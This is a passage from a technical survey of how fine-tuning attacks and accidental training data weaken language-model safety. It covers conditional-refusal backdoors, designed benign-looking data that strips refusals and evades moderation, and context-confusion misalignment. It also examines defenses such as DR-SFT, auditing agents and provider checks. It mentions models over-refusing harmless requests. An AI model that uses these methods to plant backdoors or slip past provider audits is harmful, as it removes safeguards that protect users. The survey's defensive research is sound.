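and solving for y gives the formula that Clarke and colleagues report, in which they call this quantity L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that the model should show on an everyday prompt that contains the name. The part linked to number lists has no effect there, because such a prompt has no number task.

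Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Training has linked nearly all of the trait to the task. With 5,000 closely matched clean examples, c/(a + q · n_c) falls from 30 to about 0.3, and L rises to 0.63. The table also has a column for loosely matched data.

| Clean examples | Closely matched (q = 1) | Loosely matched (q = 0.01) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
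|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few thousand closely matched examples. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here, however much clean data there is. That limit depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share, much as Souly and colleagues found for planted cues. Enough loosely matched data can also have a considerable effect.

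These values show the shape of the effect and don't predict success rates. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so it means little that 0.76 is close to the 72.0% they measured.

Measurements inside the trained models fit the explanation surprisingly well for such a simple formula. The researchers found the direction in which the original Qwen3-8B's activations move when a system prompt tells it to answer in German. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, everyday prompts moved the activations slightly in that direction, by 100 units with the name and 51 without it. In a model trained on the mixture, prompts with the name moved them 600 units in that direction, while other prompts moved them mostly in unrelated directions.

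The formula also has clear failures. It predicts that poisoned lists alone should never work, but Gemma learned to answer in German from enough of them. It predicts that more clean data always helps, but the German rate fell when poisoned examples became so rare that many training batches contained none. It also leaves out the training algorithm, yet the German backdoor did not appear at all when the researchers used a simpler optimizer.

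### What this could mean for a provider's safety data

A provider's refusals might also act as contrast data. If an attacker's harmful examples contain a cue, refusals of similar requests without the cue closely fit that description. This is an inference, because neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Clarke and colleagues mixed a provider's refusals into an attacker's upload. The first team used ordinary chat and safe recipes as clean data, and the second used material such as number lists and harmless task answers.

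There is much more reason to think that refusals would limit misbehavior to prompts with a cue than that they would make an openly harmful attack stronger. Clean data limited misbehavior in this way in several experiments from 2026, and refusals appeared to do the same when Qi and colleagues planted a cue in GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But Clarke and colleagues saw clean data strengthen only bad examples that did little alone, whereas 100 openly harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Qi and colleagues reported no run with the cue but without refusals, so their experiment can't show whether refusals made the attack stronger.

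Safety data with better coverage could weaken the attack or help it, depending on what the data covers. Refusals that include the cue directly oppose the bad examples, but refusals that match a customer's file in everything except the cue would be nearly ideal contrast data. A provider that rewrites its refusals to resemble an upload could therefore create this contrast by accident if it leaves out the cue.

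A provider's refusals can differ from a customer's examples in system prompt, template, length and style, and a model could use any of these differences to decide when to refuse. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardizing such features before mixing data from different sources. This might help, but they haven't tested it. The provider could, for example, put the customer's system prompt on its safety examples. In the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the names, which supports the idea.

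But the researchers knew which feature to remove. A provider can standardize the format of its examples much more easily than their content. Even if the provider gave every example the same template, the insecure code examples would still be about code, and an attacker can put a cue in the wording of the request itself.

In the reward hacking experiment, a model trained on the bad examples alone scored 6.7%, close enough to the original model's 4.3% that a tester could easily have passed the data as safe. The same kind of data was considerably more harmful in a mixture, so a provider that adds its own examples to a job needs to test the model trained on the final mixture. The tests also need to include prompts in the customer's own format. Dubiński and colleagues note that testers who haven't seen the bad data are unlikely to guess the cue, but a provider has the customer's file and can take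 its test formats from there.

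## 2026: harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Removing every harmful example from a customer's upload doesn't guarantee a safe model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that one pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a public set of conversations about pictures, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca generally did more damage to safety with larger learning rates and smaller batches, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. More passes over the data did not always make the model more harmful. The researchers suggest this is because an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests.

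Newer models sometimes lose much less of their safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three recent open models on a cleaned version of Alpaca. Afterward, the models' answers to AdvBench's harmful requests averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), close to their scores before fine-tuning. But other ordinary data can still weaken safety. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on SAMSum, a set of everyday chat conversations with summaries, and measured attack success rates of 20.5% to 24.8%.

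### What ordinary training does to refusal

One proposed cause is forgetting. A network keeps all its behaviors in the same weights, so training it on a new task can overwrite older behaviors, and a typical customer's file contains no refusals to counteract this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights during training. They first trained a copy of a model on harmful data and took the direction from the original weights to the copy's weights as a "danger direction." Then they fine-tuned the original model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 ordinary examples from Dolly, and at each step t they calculated

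d(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · v

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θₜ for the weights after t steps, and v for the danger direction scaled to length 1. The result measures how far the model has moved toward its harmful copy.

The distance d(t) kept growing, although the training data was harmless. Meanwhile, the model's safety score, assigned by a separate model that rates answers, fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. The score fell only to 4.0 as d(t) rose from 0 to 6, then dropped sharply even though d(t) was growing more slowly. If other models also stay fairly safe while d(t) is moderate and then fail quickly, a slightly longer fine-tuning job could be much more dangerous than a shorter one.

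These results only loosely fit the explanation that the model forgot its safety training. The researchers also measured movement along a "safety direction," which they found by giving the model extra safety training. If the model had been forgetting, it should have moved backward along this direction, but it hardly moved. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because the extra training may have changed the weights differently from the original safety training.

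Safety may also weaken because the model learns a habit of complying. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a customer's file contains helpful answers to such requests, training on it shifts the model from refusing to answering, as training on harmful examples does. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that this shift can carry over from harmless requests to harmful ones.

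This happened only when the model had initially refused many of the training requests and no superficial feature set those requests apart from others. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91% of the requests in one dataset and 94% in another. After training, the attack success rate was 69% for the dataset without an obvious feature and 5% for the dataset with one. In the latter case, the model had apparently learned an exception for requests with that feature, much as a backdoored model complies only when a cue is present.

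An honest customer could cause the same problem. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model because it refuses too many legitimate medical questions. But over-refusal probably explains little of the damage from general-purpose data, because Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

Damage could also spread because a model's representations of ordinary and harmful requests overlap. If two requests produce similar activations, a weight change that alters the answer to one tends to alter the answer to the other. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlap between a model's original safety data and the customer's data makes refusals more fragile.

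Companies don't publish their safety data, so the researchers gave Llama-2-7B its safety training themselves. For each customer dataset, they chose either the 5,000 safety examples whose representations in the model were most similar to those of the customer data, the 5,000 whose representations were least similar, or 5,000 at random. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers after customer fine-tuning.

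| Customer data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca with 3% safety data mixed in | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |

Overlap had a modest effect on its own and a larger one when the job included safety data. With only 1,000 original safety examples, the pattern was less consistent, and the random selection did worst on Alpaca.

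Timing probably explains the apparent conflict with the earlier finding that safety data works better when it resembles the customer's task. Original safety training ends before the customer's job begins, so similar customer examples can overwrite it. Safety data included in the job counteracts those examples while the model is learning from them.

### Damage that safety tests miss

Ordinary data can also impair judgments that have little to do with refusing harmful requests. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five OpenAI models and one open model. Its main training set contained 3,000 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and finding documents, with two versions of the answers. In one version, the assistant used the user's emails and files whenever they were relevant, while in the other it asked for permission first. Both versions completed the tasks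 equally well, and neither contained explicit privacy violations.

The researchers tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant has to judge whether sharing information is appropriate. Models trained on the version without permission requests lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98.1%. Models trained on the other version lost less than 1.5%. If OpenAI added safety data to these fine-tuning jobs, that data did not prevent the damage.

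Fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of emotional conversations and one of customer support, lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini by 17% to 24%. Fine-tuning on grade-school math problems barely lowered it. These experiments are good evidence that the damage can be accidental, since the datasets' creators did not intend to weaken anyone's privacy.

The same emotional and customer support data changed the models' scores on a test of malicious agent tasks by at most 2%, so a provider that ran only that test would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

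Mixing in the permission-seeking answers helped only partly. When they made up half of the data, GPT-4o-mini lost 65% of its accuracy instead of 98.1%. The two versions taught opposite habits on the same kind of office task, so neither fully determined the model's behavior. The added examples also didn't cover the privacy scenarios in the test.

### Right answers in the wrong context

A model can even learn bad behavior from answers that are entirely appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, demonstrated this with three pairs of domains. In each pair, they trained models on one domain and tested them on another in which the same behavior would be wrong:

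- Farmers and animal breeders often have good reason to select animals by sex. The test questions concerned gender equality among people, for example at work.
- Scientists often should keep and share research data. The test questions concerned private data, such as that of people who use a mobile app.
- A documentary may accurately describe an animal leaping from a cliff. The test questions asked for advice that affects people's physical safety.

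A language model wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each pair. Another model judged the training answers, and the researchers removed those labeled as misaligned, generally less than 1%. They then fine-tuned four open models and had a judge score the answers to the test questions. The table shows misalignment rates before and after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
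|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

One privacy question was whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds from its recordings. The original Llama-3-8B recommended asking for consent. After training on research data, it recommended keeping the raw recordings because background noise can reveal when people are home.

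The damage stayed mostly within the matching domain. Training Llama-3-8B on animal breeding, for instance, raised its misalignment rate to 51.1% on gender equality but only to 1.8% on the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The largest spillover was in Llama-3.2-3B, whose misalignment on privacy rose to 13.0% after training on physical risks. General tests could therefore easily miss the problem.

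Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, so these rates show how strong the effect can be, not how often it would arise by accident. The similar wording explains only part of the effect. Rewording the privacy questions lowered misalignment, but it remained well above the original models' level. Rewording the physical safety questions made little consistent difference.

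The researchers also looked for the effect in existing data. The Dolly dataset contains harmless questions that ask the model to compare options and choose one, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. The researchers trained models on 391 of these examples, then asked them similar questions about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid. These models gave more misaligned answers than models trained on the same number of random Dolly examples. This is closer to how the problem could arise by accident, although the researchers had picked out the relevant examples and written questions to match them.

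These experiments measured bad advice on sensitive questions, which may call for a thoughtful answer rather than a refusal. None of them tested whether the models would fulfil openly harmful requests.

### Generic and targeted safety data

The researchers then tried mixing generic safety data into each job of 1,000 examples. They added between 500 and 4,000 safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset covering 19 kinds of harm, or, in separate runs, the 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. On the privacy task, misalignment remained high even with four times as much safety data as training data, and adding more didn't consistently reduce it. On the other two tasks, safety data helped modestly in a few cases, including for the Qwen models on gender equality.

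Aligned answers from the affected domain worked far better. In the privacy domain, 50 of them brought all four models back to about their original misalignment rates. It took 25 for gender equality, and for physical safety it took 10 for the Llama models and 50 for the Qwen models.

These targeted examples covered the test questions almost perfectly because the researchers divided one set of questions at random, trained on some with good answers, and tested on the rest. A provider that wrote its own privacy examples would probably match the test questions less closely and need more examples.

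Good examples also helped when the researchers put them in the prompt instead of the training data. Adding 2 to 32 aligned answers from the affected domain almost eliminated the misalignment, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to pay attention to context was much less reliable. It lowered misalignment on privacy by up to six percentage points but sometimes raised it on the other tasks.

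### Why the behavior moves between contexts

Bakman and colleagues explain the transfer by how the model represents requests internally. Let h(x) be the activations in one layer for the last token of request x, before fine-tuning. In a simplified linear model, a layer multiplies these activations by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output for x shifts by

δ(x) = h(x) · ΔW

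The same ΔW applies to every request. For a training request x and a test request x′, the difference between the shifts is

δ(x) − δ(x′) = (h(x) − h(x′)) · ΔW

If the model represents the two requests similarly, h(x) − h(x′) is small, and the difference between the shifts is also small unless ΔW is large. Training on requests about keeping wildlife recordings then also changes how the model answers a question about keeping recordings of a household.

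Measurements in the trained models supported this account. In the original models, the representations of training and test questions were almost as similar to each other as those of two training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both sets of representations in similar directions. Adding the average shift measured on the training questions to the original models' activations on the test questions caused far more misalignment than adding a random shift.

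Another experiment made the model's internal representations of the training questions less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings, which suggests that the similarity helps cause the transfer. But the altered models also fit the training answers less well, with an average loss of 1.32 compared with 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may have come from learning less.

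This account also helps explain why generic safety data did so little. Such data can help when a model is forgetting to refuse harmful requests, but here the model had learned a new behavior and was applying it too widely. Examples from the affected domain correct this directly because they force the model to use the small difference between the two contexts.

The activation patterns behind the misalignment were also nearly unrelated across the three domains, whereas earlier researchers studying emergent misalignment found that different kinds of bad data produce very similar patterns. A defense that suppresses one general pattern for bad behavior would therefore be unlikely to work in all three.

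### Predicting the affected domain

To add the right safety data, a provider has to know where a behavior will cause problems. It can learn the format and task from the customer's file, which is enough to write refusals that match them. But a file about animal breeding contains nothing about hiring people. The provider would have to notice that the answers favor one sex, think of contexts in which that would be unfair, and guess in which of them the model will show the same preference.

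Covering every sensitive domain in advance would take a lot of data. If each domain needed 50 examples, 1,000 domains would need 50,000, which is 50 times the number of customer examples in these experiments. Even then, examples from a broad domain such as privacy might not cover the situation that the model gets wrong.

The representational account suggests that a provider could narrow the search by looking for sensitive questions that the model represents much like the customer's prompts, then adding those questions with safe answers. Bakman and colleagues did not test this, and they describe prevention as an open problem when the affected domain isn't known in advance.

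An honest customer could help by telling the provider how it plans to use the model, although the customer may not foresee the problem either. An attacker has an advantage because it chooses the behavior it wants and the prompts it will use to get it, and it has no reason to tell the provider about either.

### Deliberate use of harmless-looking data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might search for or design benign datasets that do as much damage as possible. They had already built a small set of examples that contained nothing toxic but trained a model to put obedience first. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged it. Fine-tuning on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%, and adding an equal number of safety examples reduced the rate to 13.0%.

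*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that some benign examples damage safety far more than others.

Wang, Hu and colleagues went further and designed harmless-looking data to create the habit of compliance. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on this data raised its average harm score for AdvBench requests to 2.82, compared with 1.13 for ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 for openly harmful data. A standard safety classifier flagged none of the designed examples but 0.6% of the Alpaca examples.

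When the researchers diluted the attack data with up to twice as many math problems or conversation summaries, the attack success rate stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture. That rate counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and the average harm score fell in some mixtures. The added data contained no refusals, so the test doesn't show how well a provider's safety data would have worked.

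An attacker can weaken safety on purpose with their designed data or Qi and colleagues' obedience examples. The experiments with Alpaca, SAMSum and customer support conversations show that an honest customer can also weaken it by accident. As with openly harmful examples, an amount of safety data that offsets accidental damage may be too small to stop an attacker.

### A defense that weighs each token

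An and colleagues studied a less subtle attack, which places harmful content inside otherwise benign training examples. A careful reader would notice the harmful part, but filters that classify each example as a whole often missed it. Rejecting every suspicious example would also discard the legitimate material it contains.

Their defense, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), sets how much the model learns from each token. It compares two fixed reference models: the original safe model and an unsafe copy that the researchers trained on 2,500 harmful examples. The two models tend to give similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe copy gives much higher probabilities to harmful text.

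Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to the next token of the customer's answer, and let p_safe and p_unsafe be the probabilities from the two references. The loss for that token is

−(1/β) · log σ(β · [log(p / p_safe) − η · log(p / p_unsafe)])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant. The number η is −1 when the safe reference model gives the token at least as high a probability as the unsafe reference model does, and approaches 1 when the unsafe model gives it a much higher probability.

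The effect is easier to see in the gradient. The experiments used β = 0.001, and with β that small, DR-SFT approximately multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

w = min(1, 2 · p_safe / (p_safe + p_unsafe))

If the safe and unsafe models give a token the same probability, w is 1 and the model being trained learns from it as usual. If the safe model gives it 1% and the unsafe model 19%, w is 0.1 and the token has a tenth of its usual influence. A harmful passage can lose most of its effect this way, while the model still learns the customer's task from the rest of the example.

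The table shows attack success rates when the researchers embedded harmful examples from Qi and colleagues in two ordinary tasks. It includes Lisa, the older defense that alternates between training on customer data and training on safety data.

| Model | Ordinary task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Math | 42.2% | 22.7% | 1.3% |
| | Summaries | 77.2% | 65.5% | 48.7% |
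| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 81.2% | 57.7% | 33.3% |
| | Summaries | 83.3% | 62.7% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Math | 91.5% | 72.8% | 42.0% |
| | Summaries | 90.0% | 82.4% | 75.4% |

DR-SFT beat the other methods in every case, but its protection was uneven. With a different harmful dataset embedded in the math problems, attack success rates against it ranged from 2.9% to 26.5%. Overall, it kept the rate below 3% in only two of nine combinations, both with Llama-2. Scores on the customer's task were at most 4.1 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

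The researchers also tested conditional refusal. They added refusals of plain harmful requests to the attack data, so that the ordinary task became the cue to comply. Without the cue, attack success was below 2% for every method. With it, the rate was 71% to 91% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20% to 49% with DR-SFT.

DR-SFT also reduced accidental loss of safety. On SAMSum with no harmful content added, attack success fell from 22.1% to 2.1% on Llama-2, from 24.8% to 13.6% on Gemma and from 20.5% to 14.2% on Qwen. With no harmful text to suppress, the method may have reduced the influence of other tokens that the unsafe copy makes more likely, such as openings that lead directly into an answer.

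The defense takes little compute by the standards of model training. On four powerful chips, the researchers trained the unsafe copy of Qwen in about a minute and calculated the reference probabilities for roughly 8,000 math examples in 52 seconds. A provider could reuse the copy but would have to repeat the calculation for each upload.

Its main weakness is that it may fail on kinds of harm missing from the unsafe copy's training data, as An and colleagues acknowledge, because the two references would then respond alike. It also works only on training text to which the unsafe copy assigns a higher probability than the other reference does. In the context-confusion experiments, the answers were correct for farms, laboratories and wildlife documentaries. Both references would probably assign these answers similar probabilities, so w would stay near 1 and the model would learn from them as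 usual.

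## 2025–2026: audits, training changes and the closing of fine-tuning services

Safety data, frozen layers and token weighting such as DR-SFT limit what a model learns from a customer's file. A provider can also inspect the dataset as a whole, audit the fine-tuned model, monitor how people use it and restrict who can fine-tune. Inspection, auditing and monitoring work better against some attack strategies than others.

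| Strategy | Inspecting the data as a set | Auditing the model | Monitoring use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful examples | Can find openly harmful text | Standard tests usually work | Can catch harmful requests and answers |
| Unfamiliar formats | Can find odd formats, but has to interpret them | Tests must use the format | The monitor must understand the format |
| Harmless-looking data | Can find patterns shared by many examples | Tests must cover the affected subject | Can catch openly harmful requests, but not subtly bad advice |
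| Conditional refusal | Can find a cue that stands out | Tests must include the cue | The cue appears when the attacker uses it |

Limiting access to fine-tuning works against all four strategies, because each begins with a fine-tuning job, but it does not prevent accidental damage by honest customers who still have access.

### Whole datasets, accounts and patterns of use

In February 2025, Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that checking training examples or model outputs one at a time has fundamental limits.

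Providers can combine signals that mean little separately, because they hold the whole upload, know which account sent it and run the finished model on their own servers.

A reviewer clearly benefits from seeing the whole dataset, because an instruction that seems like a house style in one example may look like training for obedience when it recurs in hundreds. But honest customers' datasets are repetitive too, since most are meant to teach a consistent tone, template or task. The reviewer therefore has to judge what a pattern will do to the model, which is harder than noticing it. For example, even a careful reviewer might not have objected to Bakman and colleagues' animal-breeding data.

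Account records matter because attackers can try again. Suppose an audit catches a certain attack half the time, independently on each attempt. Someone who submits the attack three times has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one model through. A provider that suspends the account the first time it catches an attack removes this advantage, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts. The provider also needs to consider a customer's jobs together. Microsoft, for example, lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so the latest training file may explain only part of the model's behavior.

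Customers have good reasons to want privacy commitments, but these can leave a provider with less evidence for linking suspicious jobs from different accounts. In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft promises that it does not store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

Monitoring has an advantage over advance testing when a model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a cue. The provider doesn't have to work out the cue as an auditor would, because the attacker eventually has to put it in a prompt, which the provider can compare with the training file. Activation probes could help detect encoded requests. However, monitoring starts only once the attacker can use the model. A suspicious pattern may take many prompts to emerge, so an attacker who needs only one dangerous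 answer may get it first unless the provider checks each answer before releasing it.

The reply is therefore a good reason not to treat the institute's result as proof that defense is impossible, but it doesn't show that the broader checks are good enough.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a broader check that combines the dataset with the model trained on it. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that they prompted to investigate a job before anyone could use the result. It could do the following, in any order and as often as it wanted:

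- read individual training examples
- request a summary of the whole dataset, which a smaller model wrote after reading the data in chunks
- send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models and compare their answers
- run a standard benchmark, the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues
- run the same benchmark with the prompts adapted to something in the training data, such as its system prompt, its format or a suspected trigger
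- write and run Python code

The adapted benchmark addresses the main weakness of standard tests, which send models ordinary harmful requests. Several of the attacked models looked fairly safe on such requests and behaved unsafely only when the prompts matched the attack. An agent that has read the fine-tuning data can guess which prompts might make the model comply, test them, and run them on the original model to check whether fine-tuning caused the behavior.

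At the end of each audit, the agent gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained its evidence. The instructions reserved 9 and 10 for severe, systematic safety failures. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more jobs from honest customers.

The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier work and five benign fine-tuning jobs. The attacks included encoded data, harmless-looking data, planted triggers and a few bad examples hidden in a large ordinary file. All 13 models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The attacks had passed the service's existing checks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged nothing in most of the attack files, and in the file with hidden bad examples it flagged only ordinary examples.

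The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of attack audits it got right when the threshold capped the rate of false positives, meaning honest jobs flagged as attacks, at a given level.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
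| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, queries and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Examples, queries and dataset summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All of these except the standard benchmark, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

In the main result, the auditing agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate. With the same tools and threshold, it caught each attack in at least some of its audits. The agent's most useful ability was reading the training data. Questioning the model without having seen that data barely helped.

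The agent often identified planted triggers and worked out encodings from the examples, then used them to get harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. It had more trouble with an encoding whose output resembled ordinary English. With the dataset summary, it could find the few bad examples in the large file, which it had tended to miss when it read only a sample.

The agent did worst on the fine-tuning job that used number lists written by a misaligned model, which contain no visible sign of an attack. When it flagged this job, it had often become suspicious of a harmless-sounding formatting instruction and used it to get harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. These cases count as detections, but they are weak evidence that the agent could recognize similar data in general.

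The exact detection rates are uncertain because each set of tools was tested on only 100 audits of honest jobs, so a 1% false-positive rate means one flagged audit. Those audits covered just five jobs, each audited 20 times, which represent little of the variety in the files that real customers upload. The rates are also sensitive to the threshold. At 1% false positives, the agent in the last row detected 56.2% of attacks, while an agent with the same tools except Python detected only 4.2%. At 5% false positives, the agent without Python detected 59.5%. A few high scores for honest jobs can force the provider to raise the threshold and lose most of its detections. Python was useful for encoded data, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the difference between 4.2% and 56.2%.

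Even if the reported rates held in practice, most flagged customers would probably be innocent, as with monitors that look for rare harmful prompts. If one job in 1,000 is an attack, out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,000 honest jobs. The agent would be workable if people reviewed the jobs it flagged, but too inaccurate for automatic bans.

Another version combined ten separate audits. An agent read their reports, could look through the full transcripts, investigated further and gave its own score. Using only training examples and model queries, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Single audits vary, and an agent can fixate on a few examples, so reviewing ten audits can correct some mistakes.

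Cost is not a serious obstacle. A single audit with examples and queries took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would cost at least $10, which is less than a tenth of the cost of an average job but a larger share for small jobs.

The choice of auditor also mattered. With examples and queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at 1% false positives, while Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B was worse at getting the attacked models to reveal their behavior. Egler and colleagues didn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the dangerous or encoded material. Models have improved much since then, so an auditor built in late 2026 would probably do better if its developer let it handle such material.

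The researchers tried unsuccessfully to distract the agent with misleading content in the training data, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also expect the agent to miss some triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They suggest giving the agent access to the model's internal activations and letting it have longer conversations with the model. They leave monitoring after deployment to future work.

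### Honest jobs with real safety problems

Some of the false positives occurred because the agent misjudged the training data. For example, it gave high scores to a job about proteins and disease because it wrongly classified the data as false medical information. Others reflected real risks. A model trained on instructions in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. A model trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes could also help someone who wanted working exploits.

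The Alpaca job raised the same difficulty, because the tools that let the agent find attacks also let it find milder, accidental damage. When the agent queried the models as well as reading the data, it found more faults in the honest jobs, which made them harder to separate from the attacks. That helps explain why querying the models lowered the detection rate at every false-positive limit in the table.

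Egler and colleagues add that a capable auditor can sometimes get harmful answers from a model that fine-tuning hasn't damaged. A harmful answer alone therefore doesn't show that the training data was an attack. Comparing it with the original model's answer helps, but when the change is subtle, the result may still depend on how hard the auditor tries to get harmful answers.

The study's labels are part of the trouble because they depend on intent. An honest customer's job counts as benign even if the resulting model is somewhat less safe, so an auditor's correct report of the loss of safety can count as a false positive. Evidence of an attack may justify closing an account, while accidental damage calls for repairing the model, perhaps with safety data from the affected subject. The provider can't determine which response is right from a single score from 0 to 10, although the agent's written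 explanation might help.

### Safety checks that providers disclose

Companies publish much less detail about their checks. OpenAI's test covers 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions, threats, hate, sexual content and sensitive data, but the company's guide does not give the pass thresholds or the test prompts. If a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed, so that the customer can improve the data. It also advises customers to run their own tests.

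Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether OpenAI adapts them to each customer's format. The auditing agent was useful because it adapted its tests in this way. Whatever OpenAI did at the time did not stop the attack models in Egler and colleagues' study.

Microsoft checks the data before training and the model afterward for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness, according to its page for GPT-4o and GPT-4. Training fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds.

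Those four categories don't explicitly include malware, fraud, economic harm or political campaigning, the topics on which safety weakened most in Qi and colleagues' tests. Microsoft may test for more than it lists, and OpenAI's "illicit" category would cover at least some of these topics.

Stricter checks can also cause problems for honest customers, as complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer who was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis says that a model failed the safety test, although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI released an update to prevent this. Customers in *Fine-tuning blocked* describe training files that OpenAI rejected as unsafe without explaining why. Because these are individual complaints about files that outsiders can't check, they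 don't show how often such errors occur.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. According to its timeline, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access that day, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create new jobs from January 6, 2027.

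Models that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with all fine-tuned versions of them, on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains one of these models at the last moment will have about a week to use it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

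OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for closing self-serve fine-tuning. In an e-mail to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company said that newer base models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in alternatives to fine-tuning, but the dates it reports match OpenAI's.

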